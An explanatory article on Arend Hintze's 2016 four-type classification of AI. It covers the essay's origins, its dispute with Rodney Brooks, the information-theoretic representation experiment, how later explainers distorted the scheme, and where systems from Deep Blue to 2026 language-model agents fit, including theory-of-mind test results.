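# Arend Hintze's four types of AI: reactive machines, limited memory, theory of mind and self-awareness

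## What the 2016 essay argues and the research behind it

The four types of AI classify systems by what they can represent. A representation here is information about the world that a system holds internally and that goes beyond what its sensors currently show. Reactive machines (Type I) form no memories and act only on the present situation. Limited memory machines (Type II) also use observations of the recent past, but do not keep them as experience to learn from. A Type III machine would have what psychologists call a theory of mind, the ability to represent what others think, feel, want and know. A Type IV machine would be self-aware, meaning it could represent itself.

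Arend Hintze proposed the scheme in November 2016 in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public. He was then an assistant professor at Michigan State University working on neuroevolution, which produces artificial brains through repeated mutation and selection in simulation instead of designing them. Robohub reprinted the essay in full as *Understanding the four types of AI, from reactive robots to self-aware beings* (2016), and the World Economic Forum ran the same text under the title *The four types of AI*.

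### The White House report

Hintze was responding to *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a survey of the field by the US government's National Science and Technology Council. In its covering letter, dated October 12, two White House officials call it "very unlikely" that machines will match the breadth of human intelligence within 20 years. Hintze welcomed this scepticism but complained that the Council wrote almost entirely about machine learning and deep learning, which Hintze calls "the boring kind of AI", and dismissed evolutionary methods "in half a sentence".

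Hintze is roughly right about how briefly the report covers evolutionary methods. The Council repeats a list by the AI researcher Pedro Domingos, who sorts the field into five "tribes", and gives one clause to the "evolutionaries", who use methods inspired by Darwinian evolution. Machine learning and deep learning each get their own subsection. But "dismissed" is too strong, since the clause contains no criticism of evolutionary methods and the other four tribes get no more space. Hintze also objected that the report brushed aside the use of computer models to understand how human intelligence evolved. The Council was more favourable to this idea than the essay suggests. It says in both its summary and its conclusion that studying machine intelligence can help people understand their own, although it doesn't mention evolution in either.

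The same pages show that there were already many ways to classify AI. A standard textbook classified systems by whether they think or act, and whether they do so like a human or rationally. The investor Frank Chen sorted the field by kind of problem, such as planning or perception. Hintze instead classifies machines by what their internal picture of the world contains.

### The four types in Hintze's own terms

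Hintze's example of a reactive machine is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue identifies the pieces on the board, predicts what moves might come next for either side, and picks the best one it can find. It ignores everything before the present position, except for a rarely used rule about repeating the same move three times. Hintze says its designers succeeded by narrowing its search, so that it stopped following lines of play it had rated as poor. AlphaGo, the Google program that beat top players of the board game Go, cannot examine every continuation either, and uses a neural network to judge how a game is developing. Hintze classifies both programs as reactive machines, or Type I, though this is open to dispute.

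Reactive machines are hard to adapt to other tasks and easy to fool. They also behave exactly the same way every time they meet the same situation. Hintze considers this good when people need to trust a machine, such as a car that should drive reliably, but bad when they want it to engage with the world.

Hintze writes that a reactive machine does not rely on an internal concept of the world, but he allows that machines at the time had either no such concept or a very limited and specialised one. Deep Blue needed some stored model of chess to look ahead. Type I therefore firmly excludes memory of the past but leaves room for a limited internal model.

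Hintze's example of limited memory is the self-driving car. A car cannot determine another vehicle's speed and direction from a single instant, so it has to identify the vehicle and track it over time. It adds these observations to a representation that programmers supplied in advance, which includes lane markings, traffic lights and curves in the road, and uses both to decide when to change lanes. The cars Hintze describes do not keep the observations afterward, so they do not build up experience over years of driving as people do.

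Hintze then asks how engineers might build systems that form full representations, remember their experiences and learn to handle new situations, and suggests evolution as a route. Such a system has no type of its own in the scheme, because it remembers too much for Type II and need not understand other minds, as Type III must. Hintze considers stopping here and calling this the important divide between existing and future machines, but continues in order to be more specific about which representations machines need and "what they need to be about". The types are ordered by what they represent. A Type I machine represents nothing of the past, and each later type adds a subject: recent events, then other agents, then the machine itself.

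Hintze explains theory of mind through human cooperation. People could form societies because they understood one another's motives and intentions and took into account what others knew, without which working together is difficult at best. A machine living among people would therefore have to understand that each person has thoughts, feelings and expectations about how others will treat them, and adjust its behaviour accordingly.

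Self-awareness extends the same ability to the machine's own states. Hintze contrasts "I want that item" with "I know I want that item". Someone who says the second is reporting a desire, not just expressing it, and that requires a representation of oneself. Hintze also gives the example of honking in traffic. People assume that a driver honking behind them is angry or impatient because that is how they feel when they honk.

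The example of the honking driver does not fit easily with the order of the types. People in the example understand another mind by consulting their own, so theory of mind (Type III) seems to draw on self-awareness (Type IV). Hintze instead describes self-awareness as an extension of theory of mind, and he does not discuss whether a machine could have either without the other.

A larger difficulty is that Hintze treats "consciousness" as another name for self-awareness. A phone that reports its battery level has a self-representation in the thinnest sense, because it holds information about its own state, but few people would conclude that it feels like anything to be a phone. Philosophers call having experiences phenomenal consciousness, and a system might have a great deal of self-representation without it. Hintze writes that AI researchers will ultimately have to understand consciousness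 and build machines that have it, but he does not say whether Type IV requires self-representation or phenomenal consciousness.

Hintze gives no dates, and the closest he comes to a forecast is saying that people are "probably far" from creating self-aware machines. He offers no test that an engineer could use to decide which type a given system belongs to. He also does not claim that machines grow more dangerous as they move up the scale; he discussed fears about AI in a separate essay in 2017. The 2016 essay ends by advising researchers to concentrate on memory, learning and decisions based on past experience.

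### The dispute with Rodney Brooks

That advice takes a side in an older argument. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published "Intelligence without representation" in the journal Artificial Intelligence. Classical AI used a central processor that manipulated explicit symbols for things in the world, and Brooks wrote that the field had "foundered" on representation. He argued that the reliance on representation would disappear if engineers built up intelligence in small steps, with each machine perceiving and acting directly in the real world.

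Brooks's alternative, subsumption architecture, stacks layers of simple behaviours. The basic units of each layer are essentially reflexes, as Müller explains in *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2007). The University at Buffalo course notes *Brooks* (2003) give the guiding idea as "Use the world as its own model", meaning that the robot keeps sensing its surroundings and does not need to consult a stored description of them.

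Hintze's essay presents Brooks as arguing that engineers should build only reactive machines, mainly because people are bad at programming accurate simulated worlds. Jordanous's *Intelligence without Representation* (2020), a history of Brooks's paper that borrows its title, gives this reading some support. It quotes a passage in which Brooks calls human-level intelligence too complex and too little understood for researchers to divide it correctly into parts. But Brooks's abstract makes a stronger claim, about what intelligence requires as well as what programmers can manage. Hintze's version is also easier to answer, because if the problem is human programmers, a method that doesn't rely on them to do the programming, such as evolution, avoids it.

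Jordanous quotes a later reply in which Brooks rejects as invalid the criticism that the paper ruled out representation altogether, and says that a robot may hold partial models of the world. The cruder reading was still common. Müller cites a standard AI textbook that attributes to Brooks the view that representation and reasoning are "cumbersome, expensive, and unnecessary", and then rejects it in half a sentence. Once partial models are allowed, the disagreement with Hintze is narrower than it appears in the essay. Both accept that a machine can hold some information about its surroundings, but they differ on how far complex behaviour depends on that information and where it should come from.

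Brooks and Hintze also both start from biology. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) argued that the design of conventional computers had shaped AI's models of thought, and that intelligence in living things is completely different. Hintze uses natural selection as his engineering method.

Hintze had argued against Brooks at more length four years before the essay. In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012) credit Brooks's approach with reaching insect-level intelligence. They argue that it works only for problems that are not "representation hungry", the philosopher Andy Clark's term for problems that require past information or knowledge of the context. They also argue that each added layer makes a system harder to build, so its designer ends up with much the same trouble as the designer of a world model. In their judgement,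 progress had stalled after 20 years, but they offer no measurement of this.

### Measuring representation

Nobody knows in advance where an evolved brain might hold a representation, or what form it would take, so Marstaller and colleagues needed a measure that works on any network. They took it from information theory, where the entropy H(X) of a variable X is the uncertainty about its value. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Two variables share information to the extent that knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other.

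Write E for the state of the environment, S for the state of the agent's sensors and M for its internal states. The measure is

R = H(E:M|S)

which is the information that M and E share once the sensors S are accounted for. An equivalent form is easier to work out by hand:

R = H(E|S) − H(E|S,M)

The first term is the uncertainty about the world that remains after reading the sensors. The second is what remains after reading the sensors and the internal states together.

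Suppose a switch is equally likely to be set to red or green. A lamp flashes the matching colour and goes dark, while the switch stays as it was. E is the switch's setting, and R is measured after the lamp goes dark. The sensors then read the same for either setting, so H(E|S) = 1 bit. If an agent stored the colour, its internal state determines the setting, so H(E|S,M) = 0 and R = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If a camera only mirrors its input, its internal state no longer holds any information about the setting, so R = 1 − 1 = 0. The camera also scores zero while the lamp is lit, because the sensors alone then give the colour and R = 0 − 0 = 0.

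Marstaller and colleagues use the camera as an example of a device that copies its surroundings without representing them. A camera with a memory card is a harder case for them. If it keeps the photograph after the lamp goes out, the formula gives it one bit too, even though the photograph doesn't affect what the camera does next. R alone detects stored information, whether or not the system uses it. But they hold that what a system represents depends on its goals, so they also check whether R correlates with success at a task.

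### The falling-block experiment

In the task, a block falls towards the bottom row of a 20-by-20 grid, where the agent can move one square left or right at each step or stay put. The agent has to catch blocks two squares wide and avoid blocks four squares wide. It has four upward-looking sensors with a blind spot in the middle, and only three of the eight possible sensor patterns identify the block for certain. Blocks also drift left or right as they fall, so the agent must compare readings from at least two moments to work out where each will land. The authors state, without showing the data, that no agent can solve the task without memory.

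The researchers tested every candidate brain on all 80 combinations of 20 starting positions, two sizes and two directions of drift. They evolved two kinds of network, each with four sensor nodes, two movement nodes and ten internal nodes. In the artificial neural network, each node takes a weighted sum of other nodes' values, and a fixed function maps the result to a value between −1 and 1. The Markov brain uses logic gates instead of weighted sums.

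Hintze, Edlund and colleagues (2017), in *Markov Brains*, describe how such a brain works. The nodes form a single list of values. At each update, every gate reads a few nodes, looks up the result in its own table and writes it to other nodes. A gate can write back to a node that it reads, which lets the brain keep a value after the input has gone. The genome is a long string of numbers. The number 42 followed by 213 marks the start of one common type of gate. The next numbers set how many inputs and outputs the gate has and where they connect, and the rest fill in its table. A mutation can therefore change both the brain's wiring and what its gates compute.

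Each run kept a population of 100 genomes. Selection was strong because each additional block handled correctly multiplied a genome's score by 1.21, and a genome's chance of leaving copies was proportional to its score. Random mutations then changed single numbers in the copies and occasionally duplicated or deleted a long stretch of the genome. Each run lasted 10,000 generations, and there were 200 runs for each kind of network.

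Eighteen of the 200 Markov-brain runs reached a perfect score, while the best neural-network run handled 77 of the 80 cases. This does not make Markov brains the better design in general. According to the paper, the two rates of evolution are not comparable, because a mutation affects a logic gate very differently from a weighted sum, and the neural networks were still improving when the runs ended. Both kinds were also tiny and shaped only by evolution, so the comparison does not apply to the large trained networks of later years.

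Average R rose over the generations in both kinds of network. Across the 200 finished runs, however, R and fitness (the share of blocks an agent handled correctly) had a rank correlation of 0.55 in the Markov brains and −0.10 in the neural networks, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The evidence that stored information helps an agent succeed therefore comes mainly from the Markov brains. Marstaller and colleagues speculate that the neural networks had difficulty storing information because their nodes can compute only one kind of function.

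Other measurements do suggest memory. As the Markov brains evolved, the current sensor reading predicted the next movement less well, which suggests that internal states had gained more control over movement. In both kinds of network, the internal states carried more information about the world two steps earlier than about the present. This fits the task, since judging a block's direction takes at least two steps.

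The authors conclude that evolution produced the capacity to represent, while each agent formed the representations themselves as it watched a block fall. By the 2016 essay's definitions, this is a modest case of limited memory, since a trial lasts 20 steps and the gates do not change with experience. The finding supports Hintze's claim that evolution can give machines representations that nobody programmed, but people may not be able to understand the result. The authors wrote out the logic of one perfect brain as eight formulas, but they still call designs of this sort "epistemically opaque".

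The experiment does not cover Types III and IV. The simulated world holds one agent and one falling block, so the agent has no other mind to represent. Researchers could in principle let E include what another agent knows or wants, and compute R as before. They would need a different measure for self-awareness, because R excludes information about a system's own past internal states.

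## How business and education writers spread and changed the scheme

The essay first spread through reprints, since The Conversation lets other outlets republish its articles. The World Economic Forum and Robohub both ran it before the end of November 2016, and the magazine Government Technology also carried it. Michigan Public's *MSU researcher looks to biological evolution for clues to improve artificial intelligence* (2017), the web page for a radio interview that January, credits both Hintze and the essay.

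After that, other writers mostly retold the essay in their own words. In April 2017 the technology blogger Kayla Matthews did so in BetaNews' *There are four types of AI*, without naming Hintze. The original is still easy to recognise, because she too calls AlphaGo a reactive machine and describes self-driving cars as adding their observations to stored information about lane markings and traffic lights. Unlike Hintze, she also offers a "real-world example" of theory of mind AI, the late-1990s robot head Kismet, which could recognise and mimic human emotions.

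Nobody appears to have counted the scheme's readers or citations, so only examples can show how far it spread. The business writer Bernard Marr published two explainers of it on the same day in July 2021. In 2026 the course provider Coursera and companies such as IBM, Lenovo and Salesforce still had explainers online. GCFGlobal teaches the four types in a free lesson, *Types of AI*, that leads to a quiz, and the freelance author John Paul Mueller covers them in an introductory For Dummies article on AI.

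Researchers in other fields adopted the scheme too. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) uses a version of it to discuss what AI could do for financial authorities. *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Smart Healthcare* (Abbas, Seol and colleagues, 2025) uses the types to sort the 84 studies it reviews.

### How Hintze's name dropped out

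Some later writers credit Hintze. Coursera cites his essay on its page about the four types, although its page *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* wrongly places him at the University of Michigan. Friedrich names the author, the year and The Conversation in *What are the 4 Types of AI?*, a consultancy's guide from 2026.

Many others present the scheme as common knowledge. Marr (2021), in *Understanding the 4 Types of Artificial intelligence*, attributes it to "the current system of classification". TechTarget's *The different types of AI explained* uses the phrase "experts often categorize". TechTarget's main definition page, *What is AI?*, lists Types 1 to 4 without crediting anyone. *Artificil Intelligence*, an unofficial copy of a very similar text, has nearly the same introductory sentence, but it begins with Hintze's name and mentions "a 2016 article". TechTarget therefore probably once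 credited Hintze and removed the credit in an update, though whoever made the copy could have added it.

The missing credit is a more serious fault in academic work, where references are supposed to lead back to the origin of an idea. *Real-world application, challenges and implication of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Mudgal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) lists 47 references, but not Hintze's essay. For the first two types, it cites a paper on AI policy in India and a web page by the training company Edureka. Its sources for theory of mind and self-awareness include a company blog post on a different subject, supervised and unsupervised learning. The paper also combines the four types with narrow, general and super AI. Three years later, Abbas and colleagues published the same combination, also for healthcare, and described it as a "unique classification".

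Errors build up when writers work from retellings. Hintze described theory of mind as the understanding that others "can have thoughts and emotions that affect their own behavior". BetaNews changed this to an understanding that people and things in an environment "can alter feelings and behaviors". Mohan and Fenn (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Theranostic Applications in Dentistry*, describe it as understanding how objects and people "might affect emotions and behaviour", which almost loses the original idea that other people have minds. They also repeat almost every detail of the Kismet example, including the robot's inability to follow a person's gaze, and list limited memory as "limited theory". They may have taken this material from an intermediate text, but their version is too close to the BetaNews article for the resemblance to be a coincidence.

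### Limited memory and training data

In Hintze's essay, limited memory covers only observations that a machine makes while operating and does not keep. Most retellings extend the term to training, when engineers use large amounts of example data to adjust a system's internal settings before it operates.

Cognitive World's *7 Types Of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 repost of a Forbes article by the technology executive Naveen Joshi, makes this change openly. Joshi writes that deep learning systems store their training data in memory, and that an image recognition system consults the training pictures when it processes a new one. This is wrong, since a trained network normally keeps the settings adjusted during training, not the pictures. Marr's second explainer, *What are the Four Types of AI?* (2021), credits the deep learning breakthroughs of 2012 with making limited memory AI possible.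 Built In's *7 Types of Artificial Intelligence* defines the type as AI that stores knowledge and uses it to learn, which is close to the opposite of what Hintze wrote.

Hintze's scheme has no separate type for machines that learn from experience, which probably encouraged writers to broaden limited memory, the nearest type, to include machine learning.

Under the wider definition, some systems change type. Hintze had called AlphaGo reactive, but GCFGlobal puts it under limited memory because it learned from past games. GCFGlobal then contrasts AlphaGo with deep learning models, which it says have "unlimited memory", even though AlphaGo was itself built on deep learning.

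Lenovo's *Understanding the 4 Types of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* handles the problem more carefully. It separates "training-time memory" (patterns learned from past data) from "inference-time context" (recent information that a system uses while running). Only the second resembles Hintze's Type II. But Lenovo counts both as limited memory, and also allows reactive machines to use trained models whose settings stay fixed. A spam filter trained on old emails that classifies each new message separately would therefore fit both definitions.

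*An interdisciplinary conceptual study of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), a preprint about assessing the benefits and risks of AI devices, tries to make the types more exact by measuring memory in days. Its table has separate rows for data kept for less than one day, less than 45 days and more than 45 days. Hintze gave no durations. The table also puts a bracketed tick beside reactive machines for the two shorter periods, although that type by definition has no memory.

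### The merger with narrow, general and super AI

Narrow, general and super AI form a separate scale, based on how broad and strong a system's abilities are. Narrow AI performs particular tasks, general AI could do any intellectual task a person can, and super AI would surpass people. Joshi's article combined this scale with the four types no later than September 2021, when Cognitive World reposted it. But Joshi explains that these are two systems of classification, and says that existing narrow AI corresponds to reactive and limited memory machines. Other writers dropped the distinction. Shopify, for example, answers the question "What are the seven types of artificial intelligence?" with a single list.

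IBM's *Understanding the different types of artificial intelligence* gives the merger its fullest form, with every type assigned to a level. Other writers who combine the two scales do not agree on where the types belong:

| Source | Reactive machines | Limited memory | Theory of mind | Self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive World | Narrow | Narrow | Not assigned | Not assigned |
| TechTarget | Narrow | Narrow | General | General |
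| IBM | Narrow | Narrow | General | Super |
| For Dummies | Narrow | General | Not assigned | Not assigned |
| Abbas and colleagues | Not assigned | Narrow | General | Super |

TechTarget and Mueller use the older terms "weak" and "strong" AI for narrow and general AI. Mueller's choice is unusual because it implies that self-driving cars already have a form of general AI.

A deeper problem is that the two scales measure different things. Hintze sorts machines by what they represent, which is a poor guide to how many tasks they can do. A care robot that could keep track of what one patient knows and wants, but was useless at everything else, would have some theory of mind and still be narrow. IBM's arrangement rules this out by definition. Its treatment of self-awareness is even harder to defend, since ordinary people are self-aware without being superintelligent.

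TechTarget leaves open whether general intelligence and self-awareness go together, but then defines superintelligence as self-aware. Danielsson and Uthemann avoid the question by replacing self-awareness with general AI as the fourth type. They warn that experts disagree about classification and that four types may be an oversimplification. Their version starts by sorting systems by memory and ends by sorting them by breadth of ability. The merger also brings fears about superintelligence into a scheme that originally made no claims about danger.

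### From an argument to a settled list

The retellings keep Hintze's list but leave out most of his argument: the White House report, the case for evolutionary methods and, almost always, the disagreement with Rodney Brooks. Johnson, in *4 Types of Artificial Intelligence*, introduces the list with "In 2020, we can classify A.I. into 4 distinct types", which makes it sound like a result the field reached that year.

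Hintze's essay refers to "the four different types of artificial intelligence" without saying that the division is a new proposal. The World Economic Forum added "what you need to know" to its headline and included a picture caption stating that there are "essentially four types". A reader of that page in 2016 could already have taken the scheme for an established one.

Joshi and Johnson also changed the basis for ordering the types. Hintze orders them by what a machine represents, whereas Joshi ranks systems by how closely they replicate human abilities. Johnson compares the types to Maslow's hierarchy of needs, a psychological model that runs from basic needs such as food up to self-fulfilment. Both writers treat the types as stages of general progress, in which a higher type is a better machine.

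### Examples that contradict the definitions

IBM, Marr and Coursera all give Netflix's recommendation engine as an example of a reactive machine. IBM defines such machines as having no memory, but then explains that Netflix's models process customers' viewing history. If the engine counts as reactive because the history is in a separate database and the model only reacts to what it receives, then ChatGPT, which IBM puts under limited memory, would be reactive too, because its model receives the earlier part of a conversation as input each time it replies.

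Writers have put self-driving cars in even more categories. Coursera says that reactive AI works well in them and, a few paragraphs later, uses them as its example of limited memory. G2, a website that reviews business software, gives them as an example of general AI. Mohan and Fenn's example of general AI is Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer. They compare its calculating speed with the human brain's, but fast calculation does not show that a machine can do every intellectual task.

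Business and education writers have narrowed theory of mind to emotion through their examples. Hintze also included what other people know and intend, and we learn little about either from a robot that reads faces, as Kismet did. IBM nevertheless calls emotion AI, which tries to recognise and respond to feelings, "a theory of mind AI currently in development". TechTarget disagrees, arguing that a machine could detect someone's emotional state and adjust its behaviour without understanding the person.

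In Hintze's essay, people infer that a driver honking behind them is angry. Marr changes the example so that a self-aware machine reports its own emotion instead of inferring someone else's, concluding "I'm feeling angry because someone cut me off in traffic". This change makes self-awareness appear to require feelings.

### The case for the scheme in teaching

The scheme has obvious appeal for teachers and business writers. It has only four types, and each seems to add one ability to the last. Deep Blue and self-driving cars are familiar examples of the first two, and readers know self-aware machines from films. A beginner can follow the scheme without mathematics. The order also lets a teacher separate existing products from speculation, although people can disagree about where that line falls.

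Mueller defends the scheme as "a better basis for understanding AI" than the division into weak and strong, because two categories are too few. This is reasonable, since a chess program and a self-driving car may both be narrow but use the past differently, and a beginner learns something from asking how. However, Mueller loses this advantage by then labeling the types weak and strong.

Lenovo makes the most detailed case for the scheme, arguing that the types help people plan projects and give them a shared vocabulary independent of any vendor's terms. If a customer asks for a "context-aware" assistant, the supplier can work out that the assistant must use recent information, and plan for storing that data and monitoring the results. Theory of mind serves as a "boundary marker". Customers often say that a chatbot understands them, and a supplier can use the category to explain that a system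 may handle language well but have no model of their beliefs and intentions. When people call a system "sentient" or "conscious", Lenovo suggests using the scheme to steer the discussion back to measurable abilities.

Lenovo also calls the categories "educational constructs", says that many real products combine several types, and advises against treating the four as a maturity model, meaning a series of stages that every system should pass through. But in its introduction, it calls each type a different stage in the evolution of AI.

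The retellings share the names of the types much more than their meanings, which weakens the argument that the scheme provides a shared vocabulary. A buyer who learned "limited memory" from Built In would expect a product that keeps learning, but Hintze's definition would lead them to expect one that forgets. In a classroom or a sales meeting, the scheme works better as a set of questions about what the system keeps from the past, for how long, and whether it learns from it while in use. Suppliers can usually answer those questions. The boundary at theory of mind is harder to use, since Lenovo concedes that standard tests can hardly measure it, and a customer who hears that a chatbot falls short of it has no simple way to check.

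## Where real AI systems fall among the four types

Hintze separates his first two types by memory, but the word can refer to three different things in a real AI system. Trained memory is what training or programming fixed in the system before anyone used it. Task memory is what the system tracks during one task, such as a drive or a conversation. Persistent memory consists of records the system keeps after a task and uses in later ones.

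Limited memory in Hintze's sense is memory of what a system observes during a task, such as his self-driving car's temporary observations of other vehicles. The car's preprogrammed representations of lane markings and traffic lights do not affect its type. If they did, no system would count as a reactive machine (Type I), because every AI system has something built into it.

| System | Fixed before use | Tracked within a task | Kept between tasks | Type, by memory alone |
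|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Chess knowledge, grandmaster games | Repeated moves only | Nothing | I |
| AlphaGo | Networks trained on human games and self-play | Age of each stone, part of its search | Nothing | II (Hintze: I) |
| Self-driving car, 2016 | Lane markings, traffic lights, curves | Movement of nearby vehicles | Nothing | II |
| Language model with only a context window | Trained network | Text in the window | Nothing | II |
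| Agent with persistent memory, 2026 | Trained network | Text and results of the current task | Saved records | Beyond II |

### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

Deep Blue fits Type I better than any other system in the table, but it has little in common with the robots of Rodney Brooks, which Hintze discusses under the same heading. Brooks's robots relied on sensing alone and had almost no internal model. A chess program built that way would have to move a piece on the real board to find out what happened next. Deep Blue used an internal model for every move it calculated, applying the rules of chess to generate possible future positions and then scoring them. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built the machine, attribute its success partly to a chess search chip and a complex evaluation function, the formula that scored positions.

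Deep Blue's designers also gave it a record of the past, a database of grandmaster games. In the opening, it could give a move a bonus because grandmasters had often played it, and if the bonus was unusually large, it could play the move without searching. This record is trained memory of other players' games, so Deep Blue is still a reactive machine.

AlphaGo is harder to keep in Type I. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. One network learned to predict expert moves from 28.4 million positions in games between strong human players. A copy of it then improved by playing about 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. Another network learned to estimate the likely winner by training on 30 million positions, each from a different game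 of self-play.

In the text that Robohub reprinted, reactive machines lack the ability "to use past experiences to inform current decisions". AlphaGo's decisions drew on millions of past games, many of them its own, so GCFGlobal moves it to limited memory (Type II). But even if training counts as memory, AlphaGo doesn't fit that type either, because what it learned in training was permanent, while the observations in Type II are temporary.

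A better reason to move AlphaGo to Type II is that its input included how many turns ago each stone was played, which the board doesn't show. In one comparison by Silver and colleagues, a network that received only the positions of the stones predicted 47.6% of expert moves, and adding the turn counts raised this to 54.7%. AlphaGo also kept only the part of its search that followed from the move actually played, but this is weaker evidence of memory because it concerns possible futures. The turn counts alone meet the requirement for Type II, because they are observations of the recent past that AlphaGo used and then dropped.

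AlphaGo could also choose different moves when it searched the same position twice, whereas Hintze says reactive machines behave the same way every time they meet the same situation. AlphaGo's search chose moves at random when it played out imaginary games, and it evaluated each position in a randomly chosen rotation or reflection.

A language model's type depends on what counts as part of the system. The network alone is reactive, because it receives the earlier conversation only as input. With its context window included, the system is Type II (limited memory), because earlier messages influence the next reply and are gone when the session ends. The same question arises for AlphaGo, whose network also received the turn counts as input. It seems fairer to classify the whole running system. Hintze classifies the self-driving car this way, without asking which component tracks the other vehicles.

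### Agents that keep records

Many AI agents in 2026 can save records after one session and use them in later ones, usually without any change to the underlying network. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) explain in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* that it costs too much to continue training a large model for each user, so models have to adapt through recorded histories of their interactions. Typically, software around the model writes notes to a file or database, searches them when a new task begins, and puts the relevant ones into the context window.

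Suppose a coding agent finds that a project's tests fail unless a database is running. It saves a note, and a week later it starts the database before running the tests. Hintze's car cannot do this because it has no "library of experience" to learn from, whereas the agent has a small one. A saved record counts only if it influences later behaviour, which excludes a log that the agent never reads.

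Persistent memory takes such agents beyond the limited memory of Type II, but it does not make them Type III. By memory alone, they belong in the unnamed gap that Hintze leaves between the two types, because he called the car's memory limited on the grounds that it kept no experience, and these agents do keep theirs. Hintze also wanted machines in this gap to build full representations and handle new situations, and saved notes do not guarantee either. Looking up a note is also arguably not learning as a driver learns, since the network's skill does not improve and the agent cannot use the lesson if it fails to find the note.

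### Tests of theory of mind

Coursera describes theory of mind and self-aware AI as "conceptual", unlike reactive machines and limited memory AI, which exist. That label is now too simple for theory of mind, given experiments on language models.

Psychologists often test theory of mind with a false-belief task. Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room. While she is away, Ben moves them to a shelf. A child is then asked where Anna will look when she comes back. The right answer is the drawer, because Anna did not see Ben move the keys. To answer correctly, the child must distinguish where the keys are from where Anna thinks they are.

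Language models began to pass theory-of-mind tests several years ago. Kosinski reported in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of newly written false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. The same year, Strachan and colleagues found GPT-4 at or above human level on a wider range of tests. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which Ullman tested GPT-3.5 on stories such as one about someone who finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 could pass the original versions, but when Ullman changed them so that the person was no longer mistaken, it often failed to recognise the difference.

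Riemer and colleagues have a more basic objection. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to respond well to that behavior. Testers assume that a person who predicts correctly will also act on the prediction, but Riemer and colleagues found models that predict correctly and then fail to act on their predictions.

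Their simplest experiment was 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measured functional theory of mind by regret, the points a player loses compared with the best possible play:

regret per round = (1/T) Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here T is the number of rounds, r*ₜ is the reward for the best response in round t, and rₜ is the reward the player received. If the opponent always plays rock, the best response is paper, which earns 1 point every round. A player who chooses at random averages 0 points, so the regret is 1 − 0 = 1.

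Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time, but its regret was 0.971, almost the same as for random play. If it had acted on its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.048. Mixtral, the best language model in this comparison, had a regret of 0.542, while a simple learning program had 0.083. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this mismatch between prediction and action the "knowing-doing gap".

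Newer models do better. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, compared 2,099 language-model players with 251 people in two games. In the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The models and people played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that adapted to their play. GPT-5 averaged 26.6 points a round, which did not differ significantly from the human result. In the other game, rock, paper, scissors against opponents of three levels of sophistication, GPT-5 adjusted its play to each level and did better than the people.

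In the inspection game, GPT-4.1 earned 18.5 points a round under ordinary instructions and 27.8 when the researchers told it to predict the employer's choice before making its own. This instruction may have helped close the knowing-doing gap, but it also helped DeepSeek, whose predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose predictions were worse than chance. Groups that changed their choice more often also tended to earn more, so some of the improvement may have come from switching more often, without any better understanding of the opponent.

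In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) tested both kinds of theory of mind with a text game. Four players in two teams watch objects go into containers and move between them, and sometimes a player leaves the room. The game then names a player who will have to say what is in a particular container, and a correct answer earns that player's team 1 point. Before the named player answers, the tested player can tell someone what a container holds, ask someone about it, or pass. Telling or asking deducts half a point, and passing deducts nothing. Telling is worth the half point when the named player is a teammate who was out of the room when the contents changed, but the tested player should pass if that teammate already has the right belief.

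Ackerman gave this game to 28 models and ten people. In a separate check, six models answering without written reasoning correctly identified a teammate's false belief 99.7% of the time. When capable models had to act on the difference between true and false beliefs, again without written reasoning, they averaged only 64.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. They often told a teammate something the teammate already believed. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect. The knowing-doing gap therefore persisted into 2026, but mainly in models that had to act without written reasoning.

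Under Hintze's definition, a Type III machine must form representations of other minds, so good behaviour alone is not enough. Riemer and colleagues think it makes no practical difference whether a model has such representations, as long as it adapts to others. Ackerman found that extra events in a story had little effect on models without written reasoning, but that extra changes in what someone knew or believed made them less accurate, which is what one would expect if the models were keeping track of beliefs. The best models of 2026 have a good claim to the part of Type III that concerns knowledge and belief. The game does not test whether they understand feelings or people's expectations about how others will treat them, which Hintze also included.

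### Self-representation and consciousness

Because Hintze equates self-awareness with consciousness, Type IV combines the question of whether a system has self-knowledge with the question of whether it is phenomenally conscious. Schwitzgebel (2025) separates the two in *AI and Consciousness*, but Hintze's equation has some basis in philosophy. Schwitzgebel's list of ten features that might be essential to consciousness includes the idea that every conscious experience involves some awareness of that experience. If this is right, consciousness requires self-representation, but it doesn't follow that any system that represents itself is conscious.

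Researchers can test self-representation when they know the right answer, as in one task in Ackerman's game. The player being tested leaves the room while others stay, then has to name what is in a container. The player should recognise that its information may be out of date and accept a penalty to ask its teammate. Without written reasoning, capable models chose correctly 53.2% of the time, barely better than guessing. They scored 89.3% when they had to judge whether a teammate's information was out of date.

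Asking the models in words whether they knew the contents raised the average only slightly, to 61.5%. But when Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew, the models chose the right action 91.9% of the time. They could use the fact that they didn't know the contents, but had trouble working it out from the story. When they reasoned in writing, some models matched the ten people, who did well on every task. Ackerman recruited those people through online groups about AI alignment and does not claim they are typical.

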